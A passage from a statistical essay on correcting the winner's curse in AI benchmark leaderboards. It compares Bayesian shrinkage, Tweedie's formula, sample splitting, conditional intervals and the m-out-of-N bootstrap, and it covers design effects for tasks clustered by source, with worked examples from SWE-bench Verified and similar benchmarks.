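Smith and Winkler proposed correcting for the optimizer's curse by combining each estimate with a prior before choosing, then using the posterior mean, not the original estimate, as the expected value. Premise 2 is that this works for a leaderboard. Mathematically, it does if the prior correctly describes the models on the leaderboard, but such a prior is hard to obtain.

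### The normal model

Suppose that the true benchmark scores in a group of comparable models follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation t. Each model's benchmark score y is its true score θ plus independent, normally distributed luck with standard error s. The prior for θ is then proportional to exp(−(θ − μ)²/2t²), and the probability of the score y, given θ, is proportional to exp(−(y − θ)²/2s²). Multiplying the two and collecting the terms in θ gives another normal curve, whose mean is

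(μ/t² + y/s²)/(1/t² + 1/s²) = μ + t²/(t² + s²) × (y − μ).

The scores have a variance of t² + s², of which only t² comes from real differences between models. The estimate therefore multiplies the score's distance from the group mean by t²/(t² + s²), an adjustment called shrinkage.

Suppose a model scores 79.2% with a standard error (s) of 1.8 points, and its group has a mean of 74% and a spread (t) of 3 points (the group's figures are invented for the example). The fraction of the model's 5.2-point lead over the mean to keep is t²/(t² + s²) = 9/12.24, or 0.735, so the estimate is 74 + 0.735 × 5.2, or about 77.8%. Its standard deviation is √(t²s²/(t² + s²)), or 1.5 points.

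The formula doesn't use the fact that the model came first, but it still removes the winner's curse. Among ten models drawn from this group, the highest score is on average 5.4 points above the group mean, and the true score of the model that achieved it is on average 4.0 points above. Shrinkage lowers the top score by exactly this 1.4-point difference on average.

Choosing the top-scoring model does not bias its posterior mean if the prior is right. The same leaderboard scores can arise from many different sets of true scores. The same model is first in every case, and its posterior mean is by definition the average of its true scores across those cases, weighted by their probability. The estimate is therefore right on average for any set of leaderboard scores. Unlike the proof of the winner's curse, this argument averages over the true scores as well as the tasks, so it needs a prior that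 gives the true scores the right probabilities.

How much the answer depends on the prior is easy to see by varying t and leaving everything else in the example alone:

| Spread of true scores, t (points) | Fraction of the distance kept | Estimate for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 75.2% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 76.9% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 77.8% |
| 6 | 0.92 | 78.8% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 79.0% |
| No limit (flat prior) | 1.00 | 79.2% |

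A flat prior gives no correction, as in the portfolio forecast. It amounts to a strong claim that the models' true scores are so far apart that luck hardly ever decides which one comes first, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance. García Rasines's lecture notes, *Selective Inference*, make the same point about "non-informative" priors in general, saying that they contain critical information about the thing in question once selection is involved.

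### Whether a Bayesian has to adjust for selection

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that a posterior distribution is "already fully conditioned on the data", so it is the same whether an analyst chose the quantity to estimate in advance or picked it for its impressive result. Frequentist statisticians, who judge a method by its performance over repeated experiments, insist on adjusting for the selection. The disagreement is awkward because a Bayesian analysis with a vague prior often gives the same numbers as an unadjusted frequentist one, which everybody agrees is wrong after selection.

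*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates Dawid's claim with a simulation of drug screening. Each run had ten compounds, and the noise variance was four times the variance of the true effects, so a compound's expected true effect was 0.2 times its measured effect. Senn picked a compound at random in 500 runs and the one with the highest measurement in another 500. The fitted slopes of true effect on measured effect were 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. A winner's measurement was usually higher, but a given measurement implied about the same expected true effect either way.

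In a later blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) explains that having a normal prior with a known mean and spread is like having already seen thousands of true effects, each measured with an enormous sample. The other nine compounds in the experiment add hardly any information to that, so it makes no difference that the top compound beat them. Dawid himself thought that such priors assume too much knowledge, and nobody has seen the true benchmark scores of thousands of comparable models.

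Senn also gives a case in which a Bayesian does have to adjust. Someone takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them into ten batches and reports only the batch with the highest average. All ten batches have the same true value, so the reported average has to be treated as the highest of ten. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) builds on this distinction, and García Rasines illustrates it with a school whose best examinees go to university. The ordinary posterior can be used to estimate each admitted student's ability, but an estimate of the school's average ability from those students' grades alone has to allow for the missing grades. Ten different models on a leaderboard are like the students, because each has its own true score. The best of ten runs of one model is like Senn's highest batch, and shrinking its score as if it came from a single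 run would remove only part of the excess.

So for a complete leaderboard of distinct models, Dawid is right about the updating, and the remaining dispute is about the prior. In a comment included in Senn's post, Dawid warns that selecting a quantity after seeing the data can enormously increase sensitivity to the prior. The table supports his warning, since changing t from 1 to 6 moves the leader's estimate by 3.5 points but would move the estimate for a model that scored 75% by only 0.7.

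Even with a correct prior, the estimates are right only on average across models. An exceptional model with a true score of 82% would typically get an estimate of about 79.9%, because the formula attributes part of its real lead to luck.

### Luck that the models share

The formula assumed that each model's luck was independent, but models on a leaderboard face the same tasks, so their luck can be correlated. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference*, extended Senn's analysis to this case and confirmed that selection makes no difference once the posterior uses every score. An analyst who uses only the top score and ignores that it was the highest can overestimate or underestimate the model's true value, depending on whether the models' luck or their true values are more strongly correlated.

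Suppose that the luck of any two models has a correlation of 0.7, and that the group averaged 74% on these tasks, matching the prior mean. The tasks were then of typical difficulty, so only the leader's own luck needs correcting. The variance of that luck is 0.3 × 1.8², or 0.97, so the fraction kept is 9/9.97, or 0.90, and the estimate rises from 77.8% to 78.7%. The simple formula would have shrunk the score almost three times as much as it should. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate would be 78.4%.

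### Learning the prior from the leaderboard

An analyst who doesn't know μ and t can estimate them from the scores, an approach called empirical Bayes. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 3.5 points and independent luck accounts for 1.8, then t² is about 3.5² − 1.8², or 9, which gives the spread of 3 in the example. (If the luck is correlated, one subtracts only the models' own part.)

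This still assumes that the true scores follow a normal curve. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, studied a method without that assumption. Let f(y) be the density of observed scores, meaning how thickly the models are crowded around the score y. Whatever the prior, f(y) is the average over all true scores θ of the normal curve for y around θ. The slope of that curve at y is its height times (θ − y)/s². Averaging over θ gives f′(y) = f(y) × (posterior mean − y)/s², and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

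posterior mean = y + s² × (slope of log f at y).

The prior does not appear in this formula. Near the top of a leaderboard, the density falls as scores rise, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. A model at 79% is more likely to be a slightly weaker model that scored high by chance than a stronger one that scored low, because there are more of the weaker models. If the density halves between 77% and 79%, log f falls by about 0.35 per point, and with a standard error of 1.8 points the formula lowers the score by 1.8² × 0.35, or about 1.1 points. When f is a normal curve, the formula reduces to the shrinkage formula above.

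To estimate the slope, Efron counted the observations in narrow bins and fitted a smooth curve to the logarithms of the counts. He tested the method on simulated sets of 1,000 observations, looking at the 20 largest and 20 smallest in each. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) calls his demonstration convincing for problems with thousands of parameters. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists, who have that many parameters, use the formula to correct the apparent effects of genetic variants, drawing on the distribution of effects across the whole genome.

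A leaderboard has far fewer entries, and the formula depends on the slope where they are sparsest. In the SWE-bench Verified snapshot, only three of the 173 scores are above 78%, so a single new entry could change the correction considerably. A normal or beta prior is more stable because the rest of the table helps determine its shape at the top, but the correction then depends on that shape being right. Xu and colleagues compared their resampling method with other corrections, including a beta-binomial version.

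### Why models are not exchangeable

Borrowing information from the rest of the table makes sense only if the models are exchangeable, meaning that nothing except the scores suggests which ones are better. They don't appear to be, because later models tend to be better. If 173 exchangeable entries had arrived in random order, we would expect a new entry to take the lead 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/173 times, or fewer than six, over the leaderboard's whole history. Xu and colleagues count 13 rises in the top score in 2025 alone.

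The entries are also related. Three of the top seven in the snapshot run Claude 4.5 Opus, and two of the top four use the same scaffold, live-SWE. Seven entries like these provide less information about how good models tend to be than seven unrelated ones would.

Senn's 2008 article models compounds that belong to chemical classes, each with its own mean. In one example, a compound has a measured effect of 3 and the other members of its class average 1. The simple prior gives an estimate of 2, however many other members there are. If there are four others and all members of a class have the same true effect, Senn's formula gives about 1.3. If the true effects within a class differ a lot, the estimate can be slightly above 2. A single class provides little evidence about how much its members differ, so the analyst has to supply much of that information, which Senn finds "a little disturbing".

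A third difficulty is that leaderboards leave out many weak models, because developers have little reason to submit a model that did badly in their own tests. The average listed score is therefore higher than the average for all the models developers built, and a prior centred on the listed average corrects too little. If the right group mean in the example were 70% instead of 74%, the estimate would be 76.8%, a point lower. The missing low scores also make the spread look too small, which makes the estimate too low, and the table doesn't show which error is larger.

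The choice of comparison group can affect the estimate as much as the factors above. If all 173 entries, old and new, averaged 55% with a spread of 15 points, the formula would keep 99% of the leader's distance from the mean and give 78.9%, compared with 77.8% for the closer group. Defining the group as "models that scored above 70%" would be circular, because luck partly determined which models scored that high.

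### A prior that uses what is known about the model

The usual reply is to weaken the assumption, since models may be exchangeable after we account for release date, family and scores on other benchmarks. Each model's prior mean is then a prediction from those facts, and t is the spread of true scores around the predictions. If the prediction for the leader is 77% and such predictions are typically off by 2 points, the estimate is 77 + 0.55 × 2.2, or 78.2%.

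*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) provides some evidence of how informative such facts are. Given two systems on the same benchmark, picking the newer one was right 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if release date were uninformative. A regression on the release date, the provider and details in the name, such as the version number or words like "mini" and "pro", picked the better system 74% of the time on a somewhat different set of systems. For the newest systems in a third set, published scores on other benchmarks were the best predictor, at 83%.

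Shan and colleagues' main idea was to get the prior from a language model. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, provider, release date and settings, along with a few sample questions from the benchmark and eight worked examples from other systems. They then asked it what fraction of the questions the system would answer correctly. They moved this estimate a quarter of the way towards 50% and gave the result, m, the same weight as four observed answers. If the system gets k of its first n questions right, the prediction is (k + 4m)/(n + 4). This is the same beta-binomial forecast as before, with an informed prior instead of the flat one.

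The error here is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (one for a correct answer, zero for a wrong one). Guessing 50% every time scores 0.250. In simulated runs of a forecasting competition, the prior lowered the score to 0.221 before the system had answered any questions. The benefit faded after about seven answers. By then, even a predictor that had started from the system's true accuracy was barely better than one that started from 50%.

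The language model's estimates are useful to someone with no results, but they add almost nothing for a company that already has 500. They were typically off by 13 to 17 points, and a prior that loose would move the leader's score only 1 or 2% of the way to the prior mean. By comparison, the illustrative prior with a spread of 3 points carries as much weight as results on 180 tasks. Language models are better at telling systems apart than at guessing a benchmark's overall level. On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, Claude's estimates explained 50 to 89% of the true differences between systems, not counting any error that affected all of them equally. Combining such estimates with a leaderboard that supplies the level might therefore give a tighter prior.

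However, those seven benchmarks and their systems all predate Claude's training cutoff, and Shan and colleagues can't tell whether its estimates relied on published results it had memorized. If they did, a company that combined Claude's estimate with the leaderboard score could be counting the same evidence twice. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, Claude ordered only 2 percentage points more of the pairs correctly than sorting by release date did, a difference that could be due to chance. Companies usually want forecasts for new models, for which this kind of prior is weakest.

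### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all the scores have the same standard error and all the models have the same prior, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. The formula multiplies every distance from the group mean by the same fraction, so the model with the highest score also has the highest posterior mean. The company would choose the same model but lower its estimate of that model's performance.

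Raw scores are hard to improve on for choosing a model. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared methods for picking the best treatment in an experiment. They found that several corrections reduced the error in the winner's estimate, but they recommend using the uncorrected averages to pick the winner whenever the treatments really differ.

Shrinking can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the leader in the example, which scored 79.2% on 500 tasks, is compared with a second model that scored 82% on 50 tasks of the same kind. The second model's standard error is 5.4 points, so with the example's prior (mean 74%, spread 3 points), the formula keeps only 23% of the score's distance from the mean and gives 75.9%. The first model gets 77.8% and ranks higher.

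A reader's comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's article, gives an example with boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of the nine labels the commenter generated was 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have picked a box with five fewer coins than the accurately labelled one.

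Different priors can also reverse a ranking, even when every model has done the same 500 tasks. Suppose one model scores 79.2% but its release date and family predict 72%, while a rival scores 78.8% and its release date and family predict 77%. If the predictions are typically off by 2 points, the estimates are 76.0% and 78.0%, so the rival ranks first. A company might accept this reversal when choosing a model for its own use. It would be hard to defend as a rule for a public leaderboard, because a newcomer could rank below an established developer after solving more of the same tasks.

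## Correcting the top score by resampling or splitting the tasks

Shrinkage needs a prior, and a poor prior can ruin the correction. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, looked at neighbourhoods in 50 American commuting zones and chose those where children from poor families seem to earn most as adults. In simulations based on these data, they fitted a normal prior and calculated credible intervals for the chosen neighbourhoods. Depending on the zone, the intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time. On average, the intervals contained it least often where the true values were furthest from a normal distribution.

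Anyone with the full table of passes and failures can correct the top score without a prior, because they can estimate from the tasks how much luck affects the ranking.

### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

The simplest correction is sample splitting. The company randomly divides the 500 tasks into two halves, picks the top model on one half and uses its score on the other half as the estimate. A model's luck on the half used for choosing doesn't affect its score on the other half, so the estimate is unbiased however many models the company compares.

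Splitting the tasks makes the estimate noisier, because it rests on 250 tasks instead of 500. At a score of 79.2%, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.6 points. Splitting also worsens the choice of model. In a simulation based on a job-training programme at 13 sites, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing the best site on half the data lowered the chosen site's average true benefit by $514, more than a quarter. If the leading models are nearly equal, a worse choice makes little difference to performance, but the estimate is still noisier.

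Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the two estimates. In simulated experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting was the best way to remove bias when the treatments were similar, while the uncorrected average did best when they differed a lot. On a leaderboard, the two halves may pick different models, in which case the average is not an estimate of either model's performance.

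### Allowing for the fact that the model won

The job-training programme JOBSTART is a real example of a winner that later disappointed. In the 1980s, its San Jose site raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the other 12 sites had little effect. The US government then tried the San Jose approach at 12 new sites, where earnings over the equivalent two years were $1,135 lower than without it. To find out whether the winner's curse could explain this, Andrews and colleagues used a method that uses all the data both to choose the best site and to estimate its effect.

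A winner's score has to be above the runner-up's, so if the scores are independent, the winning score follows a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. For any assumed true score, the method uses this curve to calculate the chance that a winner would score at least as high as this one did. The estimate is the true score that makes this chance 50%, and the 95% interval contains all true scores that make it between 2.5% and 97.5%.

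Suppose a model wins with 79.2% on 500 tasks and the runner-up has 74.2%. The corrected interval for the winner's true score is 75.4% to 82.8%, almost the same as the ordinary interval. If the runner-up has 78.8% instead, the corrected interval is about 49% to 82%, and the best estimate falls to 74%. The interval extends so low because a narrow win is compatible with very low true scores. A model with a true score of 60% would hardly ever beat a score of 78.8%, but if it did, its margin would be under 0.4 points about nine times in ten. A correlation of 0.7 between the two models' scores would raise the lower end to about 70%. For an exact tie, like the one at the top of the SWE-bench Verified snapshot, the method gives no finite answer.

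The San Jose site was so far ahead of the others that the correction changed its estimated effect by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues also calculated a corrected forecast interval for the new sites, and the actual result was well outside it. They concluded that the programme really had worked better in San Jose, perhaps because of its links with local employers.

The conditional method can give wide intervals when the top scores are close. For the neighbourhoods, the intervals averaged 1.1 percentile points of income wide without correction and 21.5 with the conditional method. Andrews and colleagues usually recommend a hybrid method. It first calculates an interval for every option, wide enough that all the intervals contain their true values at once with 99.5% probability. It then applies the conditional method within the winner's interval. The hybrid method reduced the average width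 to 3.6 points.

The hybrid's guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all the options that might have won. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a contest in which one candidate was truly better than the rest by four standard errors. Their 90% intervals, widened to allow for the number of candidates, contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. Someone relying on these intervals would therefore be most overconfident after a bad choice. A company buying one model would like a guarantee for that particular model, but when the leaders are less than a point apart, an interval with that guarantee may be too wide to be useful.

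Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get such a guarantee with shorter intervals by choosing the winner partly at random, with higher scorers much more likely to be picked. In their first example, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs, and the randomness hardly worsened the choice. A company could choose a model this way, but only if it had not already settled on the top scorer.

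### Resampling the tasks

Xu and colleagues correct the top score with a version of the bootstrap, a method that treats the data at hand as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them. For a leaderboard with 500 tasks, the ordinary bootstrap draws 500 of them at random, allowing repeats, and ranks the models again on this resample. Luck in the draw raises the winner's score on the resample. Its score on the original 500 tasks stands in for its true score, so the difference between the two scores measures the excess.

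The bootstrap correction fails when models are truly tied. Two equally good models will rarely have the same score, and the bootstrap treats the accidental gap between them as real. The model that happened to score higher is favored in every resample, so the two swap places too rarely and the measured excess is too small. Adding tasks doesn't help, because the accidental gap and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) proves that, for estimates whose errors are normal in large samples, the ordinary bootstrap works only if the quantity of interest varies smoothly with the true values. The maximum of two scores doesn't, because it has a kink where they are equal.

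The remedy is to draw fewer tasks than the benchmark has, which makes the resamples noisier and the accidental gaps less important. This is the m-out-of-N bootstrap, where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark and m the number drawn. For SWE-bench Verified it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats. (Xu and colleagues set m to N to the power 0.9, rounded down.) Keep every model's result on each drawn task, so that the models' tendency to fail the same tasks is preserved.
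2. Rank all 173 models by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the new winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), here √(268/500) or 0.73, because luck has a larger effect on 268 tasks than on 500.

The result is the amount to subtract from the top score. Repeating the calculation for the models ranked second, third and so on gives a correction for every rank.

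For two equally good models, one can work out how much of the excess the method finds. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on N tasks. If the observed gap is D, the ordinary bootstrap estimates the excess as s × φ(D/s), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The right answer uses D = 0, where the curve is highest. But D varies with standard deviation s, and averaging over it gives only 1/√2, or 71%, of the true excess. With m tasks per resample, the fraction becomes

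1/√(1 + m/N).

The correction should remove 81% of the excess with 268 tasks out of 500, and 96% with 41. In Xu and colleagues' simulations of two models with true scores of 50% and 50.5%, it removed 82% and 96%, respectively.

Small resamples make the correction too large when one model really is better. With true scores of 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always wins, and the true excess is below 0.01 points. The method still subtracted an average of 0.18 points with 268 tasks and 0.82 points with 41, because a real difference may not show up in a small resample.

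Xu and colleagues prove that for large benchmarks the correction removes the main part of the excess, leaving an error that shrinks faster than 1/√N. The theorem assumes that tasks are independent draws from one population and that models fall into tiers, with exactly equal true scores within a tier and a real gap between tiers. They call the exact ties a deliberate idealization. The theorem also requires m/N to approach zero. With their choice of m, this ratio is 0.54 for 500 tasks and would fall to 0.1 only at ten billion tasks. The theorem therefore gives little support for using the correction on benchmarks of realistic size, and the evidence for it comes mostly from tests.

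### How much the top scores fall

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven were above one point. The table gives six of them. Tau2 tests models on simulated customer-service cases. WildBench uses requests from real users, and a language model marks the answers.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected score |
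|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% |

The two benchmarks with 50 tasks have the largest corrections. Tau2 Telecom doesn't have many more tasks, but its leader is well ahead and scores close to 100%, so luck had little to do with its first place.

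For SWE-bench Verified, the correction is 1.12 points for first place and about 0.7 for second. Two models tie for these places, so each gets the average correction, 0.90 points. A company that picks one of the two at random should therefore expect about 78.3% on new tasks of the same kind.

That figure depends on m, which the analyst must choose instead of a prior, and there is no generally accepted rule for choosing it. When Xu and colleagues lowered the exponent from 0.9 to 0.4, which reduces m from 268 to 12, the correction for first place on this leaderboard rose from 1.12 to 1.91 points. On all 14 benchmarks, the exponent of 0.9 gave the smallest correction in this range.

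The correction is also large compared with typical increases in the top score. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. The comparison is rough, because luck had inflated the old record as well as the new one, and the 0.9 points is an estimate for the leaders of February 2026. A small rise can still be a real improvement, but the scores alone are weak evidence of one.

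### Ranks and tiers

The same resamples show that the order could easily have been different. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also give each model a rank interval that excludes its best 10% and worst 10% of ranks. For both leaders, this interval runs from 1st to 6th.

They then group the models into tiers. Going down the table, they add each model to the current tier if all the intervals in the tier would still have at least one rank in common, and otherwise start a new tier. The top tier of SWE-bench Verified contains 13 of the 173 models, and the intervals of all 13 include 6th place. Intervals that cover 95% of the ranks instead of 80% would put 24 models in the top tier. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks have more than one model in the top tier, and LiveBench instruction following has 19.

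An 80% rank interval of this kind doesn't have an 80% chance of containing the model's true rank. It describes how ranks vary between resamples, and these have only 268 tasks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested another set of bootstrap rank intervals on simulated leaderboards. The intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied but only 66% of the time when some were. (For tied models, an interval had to contain all the ranks they shared.)

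Their alternative is to test every pair of models on the same tasks, with stricter thresholds to allow for the number of tests, and use the results to calculate an interval for each model's rank. If two models are significantly better than a given one, its interval starts at third place, and the number of significantly worse models determines where it ends. These intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, even with ties. A company could use them to rule models out when making a shortlist, but not to predict how well a model will perform.

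### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues first checked the correction by splitting each of the 14 benchmarks at random into two halves, 200 times. They ranked the models on one half, corrected the top score and compared it with the same model's score on the other half. Without the correction, the top score was off by an average of 2.38 points. With it, the average error was 0.73. (They averaged over the 200 splits before ignoring the sign, so these figures measure bias and leave out the scatter from split to split.)

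The correction reduced the error from 1.96 to 0.18 points on SWE-bench Verified. On LiveBench instruction following, it was much too small and reduced the error only from 7.83 to 3.22 points. On Tau2 Airline, it was 1.59 points too large. On Tau2 Telecom and the combined LiveBench tasks, the corrected score was less accurate than the raw score. Both have a clear leader, and their raw scores had little error to correct.

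They also simulated 100 leaderboards with known true scores, using 173 models and 472 tasks modelled on SWE-bench Verified. This let them compare several corrections of the winner's score. The root mean squared error in the table measures the typical size of an error, including both bias and scatter:

| Correction | Average error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
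| Empirical Bayes (beta prior) | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |

The m-out-of-N bootstrap removed 85% of the bias but only about a fifth of the typical error. Most of the remaining error is ordinary luck with the tasks, which no correction for selection can remove. The correction is also a noisy estimate, so it slightly increased the scatter of the errors, leaving out the bias, from about 1.4 to 1.5 points.

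Unlike the simple method of choosing on one half, repeated splitting in this table ranks the models on all the tasks, which keeps the better choice that comes from using every task. It then estimates the excess by splitting the tasks in half 200 times, averaging the results and dividing by √2 to allow for the larger benchmark. It had the smallest bias, but its corrections varied more between simulated leaderboards than those of the m-out-of-N bootstrap, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points compared with 0.29. The two methods' typical errors differ by less than 0.1 points, so a company could reasonably use either.

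Empirical Bayes did badly here because of the prior. Xu and colleagues fitted the prior to all 173 models, whose scores vary so much that the method lowered the winner's score by only 0.32 points on average. The same thing happened in the shrinkage example when the comparison group was the whole leaderboard. The prior also ignored the correlation between models. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to this version of empirical Bayes, and a prior based on more closely related models might have done better.

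They also warn that when the differences between models are about as large as the noise, their correction can leave some bias or overcorrect. The correction also accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks. If a developer left out its worse versions or trained on the tasks, the table of passes and failures doesn't show it, so resampling that table can't correct for it.

### Tasks from the same repository

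The theorem assumes that tasks are independent, which is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified, where many tasks share a repository. Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis in two other ways. In one, they kept each repository's share of the tasks roughly fixed, as if any new version of the benchmark would have the same mix. In the other, they moved the results for all tasks from a repository up or down together, as if a new version would use different repositories.

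The correction for first place hardly changed. It was 1.12 points originally, 1.20 with a fixed mix of tasks and 1.16 when resampling kept whole repositories together. The top tier had 13, 12 and 4 models, respectively.

The figures for whole repositories are hard to compare with the others because that analysis didn't use smaller resamples. This makes it more like the ordinary bootstrap, which tends to find less of the excess. In the simulated leaderboards, the ordinary bootstrap subtracted 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.20 for the m-out-of-N bootstrap. The result of 1.16 may therefore mean that the grouping adds to the excess but the difference in method hides it. Larger samples also make the ranks look more stable, which could explain part of the fall from 13 models to 4. Xu and colleagues call the analysis a stress test because it has only 12 repositories and their theorem doesn't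 cover it.

Tau2 Telecom's 114 tasks fall into three types of customer problem. Resampling whole types instead of individual tasks raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points and lowered the share of resamples in which the leader came first from 94.3% to 75.5%. Three groups are too few for a reliable estimate, but a lead that looks secure when the tasks are treated as independent is less secure if it depends on which types of problem the benchmark includes.

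## When benchmark tasks are not independent draws

The top-scoring model's lead on Tau2 Telecom no longer looked secure once Xu and colleagues resampled whole types of problem. Premise 3 requires future tasks to be exchangeable with the benchmark's tasks, while the usual standard error assumes that tasks are independent draws from one population. These assumptions are related, but either can fail while the other holds.

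Fortini and Petrone explain the relation with an urn of balls in two colours, mixed in an unknown proportion. The order of the draws carries no information, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent for someone who doesn't know the proportion, because each ball is evidence about the proportion and so about the next ball. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved more generally that any infinite exchangeable series of passes and failures behaves as if someone had first drawn a pass rate from a prior and then drawn each result independently at that rate. A forecast therefore needs only the numbers of passes and failures, which are all the beta-binomial forecast uses.

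Results on tasks that share a source, such as a code repository, are correlated even when the overall pass rate is known. If new sources are exchangeable with the old ones, a forecast is still possible, but it must be wide enough to allow for this correlation. Benchmark tasks may not be exchangeable with future tasks if they were hand-picked or filtered, or if the pass rate changes with a task's date. When they aren't exchangeable, the forecast is centred on the wrong value, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't correct it.

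### The design effect

Suppose a benchmark has n tasks, m from each source, and a model's result on one task has variance v. Let r be the correlation between the model's results on two tasks from the same source. (In the winner's curse formula, r was the correlation between two models' scores.) The sum of the m results from one source has a variance made up of m terms of size v and m(m − 1) covariances of size rv, or mv × [1 + (m − 1)r] in total. Results from different sources are independent, so the variances of the n/m sums add up. Dividing by n² to get from the sum to the average gives

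variance of the score = (v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. The standard error is multiplied by its square root. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, r is also the share of the variance in results that lies between sources. If r is zero, grouping tasks by source doesn't affect the standard error, and if r is one, all m tasks from a source provide only as much information as a single task.

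Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models each answered 120 prompts five times, giving 20 answers per prompt. r was 0.258, so the design effect is 5.90 and the 2,400 answers are as informative as 407 independent ones.

Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks whose questions fall into obvious groups. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 text passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has ten versions of each maths question in different languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. If all groups within a benchmark were the same size, these ratios would correspond to r values of about 0.54, 0.28 and 0.1.

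### Ten templates instead of a hundred

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. Problems from the same template differ in details such as the numbers. Qiu had a small maths model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100, keeping the mix of difficulty levels constant but varying the number of templates.

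| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula treats all 100 problems as independent, even when they share a template. Differences between templates explained about three quarters of the variance in success rates, so a tenth variant of the same template added very little information. Resampling whole templates helped, but ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ.

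With r estimated at 0.74, the design effect for ten templates is 7.66, so the standard deviation should be 2.77 times that of the 100-template sets. The measured ratio was about 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the pool had only 250. A set that uses 100 of them can't differ much from the whole pool, so scores on the 100-template sets varied less than the formula assumes. This is also why the coverage in the first row is above 95%. After Qiu corrected for the limited pool, the formula predicted a ratio of 3.49, and the measured ratio was 3.52 on questions not used to estimate r.

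### Twelve repositories

On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same repository have much less in common. Across 129 public submissions, differences between repositories accounted for a median of only 3.4% of the variance in task results. Scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories instead raised it to 9.0.

A small r can still matter when m is large. The 500 tasks come from 12 repositories, an average of about 42 each, which gives a design effect of 2.4. That figure is too low because the repositories have very different numbers of tasks. When sizes differ, m becomes the sum of the squared sizes divided by n, which gives larger repositories more weight. Django alone supplies 231 of the 500 tasks, so the weighted average size is about 129. The design effect is then about 5.4, and the leaders' standard error rises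 from 1.8 to about 4.2 points.

The larger figure applies to forecasts about new repositories. If the new tasks came from the same 12 repositories in the same proportions, the choice of repositories would add no random variation, and 1.8 points would be about right or slightly too high.

### Sources without labels

To use the formula, an analyst has to know which tasks belong together. Qiu uses MATH-500, a set of competition problems with no source labels, to show how a plausible grouping can mislead. He sorted the problems into 35 cells by subject and difficulty and drew sets made up of whole cells. The formula predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times the baseline, and the measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the intervals accordingly raised their coverage from 58% to 95%.

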